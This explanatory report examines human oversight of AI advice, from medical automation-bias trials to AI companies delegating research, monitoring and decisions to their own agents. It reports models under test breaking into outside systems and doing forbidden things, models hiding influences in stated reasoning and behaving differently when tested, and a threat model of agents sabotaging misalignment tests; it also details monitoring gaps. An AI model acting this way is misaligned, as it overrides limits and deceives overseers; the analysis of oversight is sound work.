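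The biased model therefore lowered accuracy almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these figures, a hospital that didn't know which kind it had bought could expect the advice to improve average accuracy only if the chance of having the biased model were below about 20%. The hospital would do better to find the bias before using the model, which again is a job more for developers and auditors than for doctors.

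Experience helps doctors catch wrong AI advice, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A clinic that uses AI because it has no expert will therefore have the reviewers least able to correct it. Matthias made a similar argument about software for places without a pathologist.

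### What explanations change

An explanation of a model's diagnosis should help clinicians if it reveals a flaw in how the model reached it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, the highlighted areas could be irrelevant to the disease, such as the bones when the diagnosis was pneumonia.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change with an explanation |
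|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations slightly improved the clinicians' accuracy in both cases, but most of the loss caused by the biased model remained. The improvement with the biased model was small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could have this kind of systematic bias, so many may not have known what a suspicious explanation looked like.

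Explanations can also speed up agreement with AI advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays with AI advice to 220 physicians. Some advice came with a box around the suspicious area, and some with similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw a box were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of the diagnoses were right with either kind of explanation. The box also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether or not it was correct, which helps a busy clinic with an accurate system but not someone whose job is to catch errors.

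The wider evidence on explanations is also discouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations did not significantly change how well human-AI combinations performed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a literature review, concludes that detailed explanations can overload clinicians and so reinforce the automation bias they were meant to reduce. The review contains no new measurements, but it suggests why the most complete explanation may not be the most useful.

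Fok and Weld argue persuasively in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it lets them verify the answer. A doctor can look up the potassium level when a program recommends stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is 6.1. But if the program highlights part of an X-ray, she still has to interpret that part herself. Their argument supports the FDA's request that software show the patient's data and any gaps in it more than it supports the idea that describing the algorithm will help a doctor with a particular patient.

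### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a doctor may take this text as an explanation. Researchers have tested whether the explanation is faithful by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 points across a set of reasoning tasks. The models almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

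Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested the same idea on models trained to reason at length. They added hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

The hints were also simple enough for a model to use without working anything out. In a later study from 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the hints harder, so that the models had to reason to use them. Their written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hints. Stated reasoning therefore seems more informative about long calculations than about small influences on a judgement.

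A doctor can still check the facts and logic in a model's explanation, but the explanation may leave out something that influenced the diagnosis. If her own note says "probably just anxiety", the model may lean towards anxiety and then justify the diagnosis by citing only the symptoms. She could test this by removing the phrase and asking again, which takes longer but provides better evidence than the explanation. A company would have a similar problem if it used such an explanation to comply with European law, which requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied.

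### A friend-or-foe experiment

Medical trials involve experts at work, but Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence, which was to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have received.

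People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were better at judging when to accept its advice. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own answers also affected whether they changed their answers.

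A short course could therefore make an operator more trusting without making her better at spotting errors. This is a plausible risk for crews like those of the Patriot batteries, who were trained to trust the system. But the participants in the experiment were members of the public who hadn't trained together, weren't under attack, and couldn't cause a death by answering wrongly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how trust changes with knowledge than about how often soldiers would make mistakes.

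### Patients don't fight back

Medicine's results may not transfer to defence, mainly because an attacker who learns what a system detects can change his behaviour. A sensitivity of 87% measured last year may then be a poor guide to how well the system detects attacks now. Retinopathy, by contrast, looks much the same after a clinic buys a new camera.

Prescriptions are a partial exception, since some patients may lie to obtain drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, and hard stops prevent the system from issuing controlled drugs. A military can't similarly exclude the cases with the most determined adversaries, because it has the system to handle those cases.

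Defence also produces far fewer cases to learn from. The retinopathy trial included 198 people with the disease, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points, whereas Patriot units made only 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. A hospital can recall patients and compare the software's diagnosis with a better examination, but an army may never find out whether a building it destroyed was a barracks.

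Time is another difference. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the doctors still accepted many of the planted errors. A Patriot crew with a minute or less would probably do worse. An analyst reviewing a fixed target or a suspicious computer file can have as long as those doctors, so the medical evidence applies more closely to her work.

Armies and companies can copy some of the methods used to test medical AI, even where the numbers don't apply to them. They can freeze a system before testing it, set the required error rates in advance and have independent experts determine the right answers. Unlike a clinic, they would also have to let a skilled opponent try to defeat both the software and its reviewers, and repeat the test whenever the opponent learned something new.

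## AI companies handing decisions to their own systems

Companies that build advanced AI must also decide how much of their own work to delegate to it. Their AI agents already write most of the code for new models, run experiments and monitor other agents. Some of this work affects safety, since an agent that helps test a new model can influence whether people think the model is safe to release.

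Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all said that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some broke into outside systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by moving dozens of employees to safety work and announcing that more than 100 others would follow. It has also slowed development of new models with a six-week delay, which it will review in January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the incidents were not the reason for the delay.

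### How much the companies delegate

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale of six automation levels it is based on. The table shows how Anthropic's work divides between the levels.

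| Level | Who does what | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI works fully autonomously | None of the work measured |
| 4, "AI leads" | AI completes most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the output | 26% |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the parts | More than 64% |
| 0–2 | AI does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

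A person still approves the output at level 4, so Claude does not make 26% of the company's decisions alone. But it makes many smaller choices along the way that the approver may never hear about. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, so an outside check would be useful.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This ratio is a poor measure of how much authority the agents have, because thousands of them could be running routine tests that people chose. OpenAI wants to have a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

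The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. People still control the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

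Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress has only doubled, so either they overestimate the benefit or another part of the process limits progress.

### Who checks the agents

AI also does most of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the software flags one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that the agents produce 50–100 million a week. If so, people read at most about one in a million.

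This calculation makes human oversight look weaker than it is, because it counts only dedicated safety reviews and leaves out engineers who read the code an agent wrote for them. Most transcripts are also presumably routine. The Swedish breast-screening trial likewise used software to set how much human attention each case received, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. At Anthropic, nobody on the safety team sees a transcript unless the monitoring software flags it, and that software may have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the human part of this review.

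Human review is also hard to expand quickly. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years, although they could presumably speed up in an emergency. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, so the company could have saved more time by letting the first reviewer, or the monitor itself, pause the run.

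### The case for delegation

Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work. The incentive to hand over the remaining human decisions grows as more of the process is automated. Suppose a project takes nine weeks of work that AI can speed up, plus one week in which people study the results and decide what to do next. At first, removing the human week would save only a tenth of the time. Once AI cuts the nine weeks to one, removing the human week would save half.

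Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the waits would cut a session to about a fifth of its length, but would also remove whatever checking people did during them. Companies also expect that an early lead could compound once models help build their successors, so each has reason to fear that a rival will remove the human steps first.

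Volume is a strong argument for handing monitoring to AI, because nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week. It is a much weaker argument for handing over the decision to release a model or start a large training run, because a company makes relatively few such decisions and could spend several days on each. Competition sets the deadline for these decisions, so companies could agree to relax it, which they could not do with the flight time of a missile. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not.

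### What handoff means

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to a company's own agents. They divide it into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decision-making includes setting the direction of research and authorising actions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong. Handoff is complete when agents build their successors without any human direction, work, review or authorisation.

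A major worry is that a company will delegate decisions to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model is aligned, and models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour during them. An agent with an employee's access could influence how the company trains the next model and sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. The next model might then have the same hidden goals and be better able to pursue them.

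The paper's summary overstates the evidence for how far this process has gone. It cites the 26% figure to support the claim that companies are increasingly handing off decisions such as safety assessments and deployment, but the body of the paper acknowledges that senior staff still make the consequential decisions. The evidence of change is stronger for research direction. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the overall direction.

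### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues want each company to declare which decisions it will never delegate. Their suggestions include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents, but they do not insist on a particular list. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

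They also suggest reserving decisions to shut down agents or training runs for people, which seems wrong in at least some cases. Pausing a run is usually reversible, since the company can restart it from a saved copy, and waiting for approval could let a misbehaving agent do more damage. It would be better to let a monitor pause a run at once and require a person's approval to restart it. Reserving the decision for people makes more sense for the agents that do the monitoring, because shutting them down would weaken oversight.

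A list does not show whether people really make the decisions on it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents were secretly assigned to favour particular options, and people chose those options 86% of the time. They don't give the share who would have chosen the same options without the agents, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' influence, but it is a good reason to test the people who approve decisions.

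One proposed test is to submit deliberately flawed proposals and report how many the approvers reject. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. But major decisions are rare at AI companies, so the sample would be small. If approvers reject 18 of 20 planted proposals, the 95% confidence interval for their true rejection rate is about 68% to 99%. Approvers who suspect a test will also be more careful than usual, and a flaw that a tester invents may be easier to spot than one a capable agent has tried to hide.

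For routine review, the company would plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the software and the people. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws, the monitor flags 90, an AI filter passes 60 of those to people, and the people recognise 50. A test of the monitor alone would show a 10% miss rate, but the full review misses 50%. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, so it may benefit if such tests become standard. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

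Finally, companies would describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. This would reveal weak permissions, though a company can report only the breaches it discovers. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the US government, publicly or in confidence, and let outsiders check the reports. They also want companies to report automation levels for each kind of task, because a company-wide average could hide a line of research that agents already run from start to finish.

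### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to expert agencies. Congress, for example, cannot write every rule on air pollution or drug safety itself. But an agency knows more than those who oversee it, and it may pursue other goals, for example by serving the industry it is supposed to regulate. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that anyone who uses AI to govern AI faces the same two problems. Administrative law has developed ways of controlling agencies without taking over their work.

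| Doctrine | What US law requires | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on delegation | Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit about major questions | People define the purpose and limits of each task and keep the most important decisions |
| Reasons | The agency must give its true reasons, not a justification it invented later | The system records its reasons when it decides |
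| Procedure | The agency must consider the whole record and usually invite public comment on new rules | The system follows fixed steps and takes account of people's views |
| Review | Courts check the agency's reasons and procedure even if they can't judge the technical answer | A reviewer checks the record and can overturn the decision |

AI would still do considerable work in Caputo's examples. An AI system might propose the capability level at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, as long as people gave it clear guidance and an accountable person accepted or rejected the result. It might also decide where to direct red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with human approval for any large change. The analogy also gives some support to delegation, since Congress would do a worse job if it tried to make every technical decision itself.

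Caputo accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit AI but doesn't go into much detail. The requirement to give reasons is probably the hardest to apply to AI. A court can compare an agency's explanation with its memos and the evidence it had at the time, whereas a model can give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with hints showed. Caputo suggests that researchers may eventually be able to look inside a model and learn more about its reasons than a court can about an official's. A company that relied on this would first have to show that the method works.

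Congress, agencies and courts are separate institutions, but in an AI company the same managers set the limits, profit from the work and choose the reviewers, and the reviewer may be another copy of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Such a review may catch some mistakes, but it can't replace the independent review a court provides.

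AI agents also act faster than government agencies. An agency may take a year to write a rule, and a court can suspend the rule while it considers a challenge. AI agents can take thousands of actions before anyone reviews the first one, so detailed procedure suits only a small number of major decisions. Voters can also replace the members of Congress who gave an agency its powers, but not a company's managers.

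AI should be easier to control than an agency in one respect, because a company can test a model in ways that no court can test an official. The company can give the model the same case a hundred times, changing one fact each time, or test it on cases with known answers.

### Audits, the accord and embedded evaluators

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed public rules mostly do not require companies to disclose specific information about handing decisions to their own AI systems. The table compares three arrangements that would let outsiders examine a company.

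| Arrangement | Legal force | What it could reveal about delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 | State legislation | Whether the company keeps the commitments that the audit covers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Whether internal controls exist and work, if the auditor's findings are published |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Company pledges | Who makes decisions in practice, if the evaluators may report it |

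An auditor under SB 315 needs specific commitments to check. If a company has promised that a named executive will approve every deployment, for example, the auditor can look for her approval and ask what evidence she saw. But an auditor could confirm that a company followed all its policies and still learn nothing about delegation if the company never said which decisions it reserves for people. The list that Pistillo and colleagues propose would therefore make audits more useful.

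President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. That committee could ask how much the company delegates to its own AI systems and whether approvers pass the seeded tests. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and each company could answer those questions in its own way or not at all.

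Embedded evaluators would probably see the most, because they could watch decisions as people make them. Amodei proposed them in his September essay and named METR as a suitable evaluator. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's. An evaluator could notice that an executive approves every proposal within a minute, which the company's written policy would not show. However, access alone does not entitle evaluators to disclose what they find.

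In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state go further on disclosure by requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. Such reporting would make companies easier to compare, but it would not show whether the people who approve the work are exercising any judgement.

### The dispute over confidentiality

METR had good access when it assessed Anthropic but limited freedom to publish what it found. It submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped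 midway through the assessment.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. METR replies that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public was given the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

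McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training method that rivals could copy, but it doesn't justify withholding the same information from a regulator that can keep it confidential. It also doesn't apply to most of what Pistillo and colleagues want to know, since a rival would learn little about training models from a list of reserved decisions or the number of planted flaws that reviewers missed.

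Confidentiality also limited what the public knew about a safety threshold. Anthropic's policy calls for further precautions once AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

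METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that they appeared to have crossed it. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

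On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on what it expects from future models and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold on its own. METR's review may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently. But METR could challenge the August statement only because it had seen the private report. An auditor who received only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.
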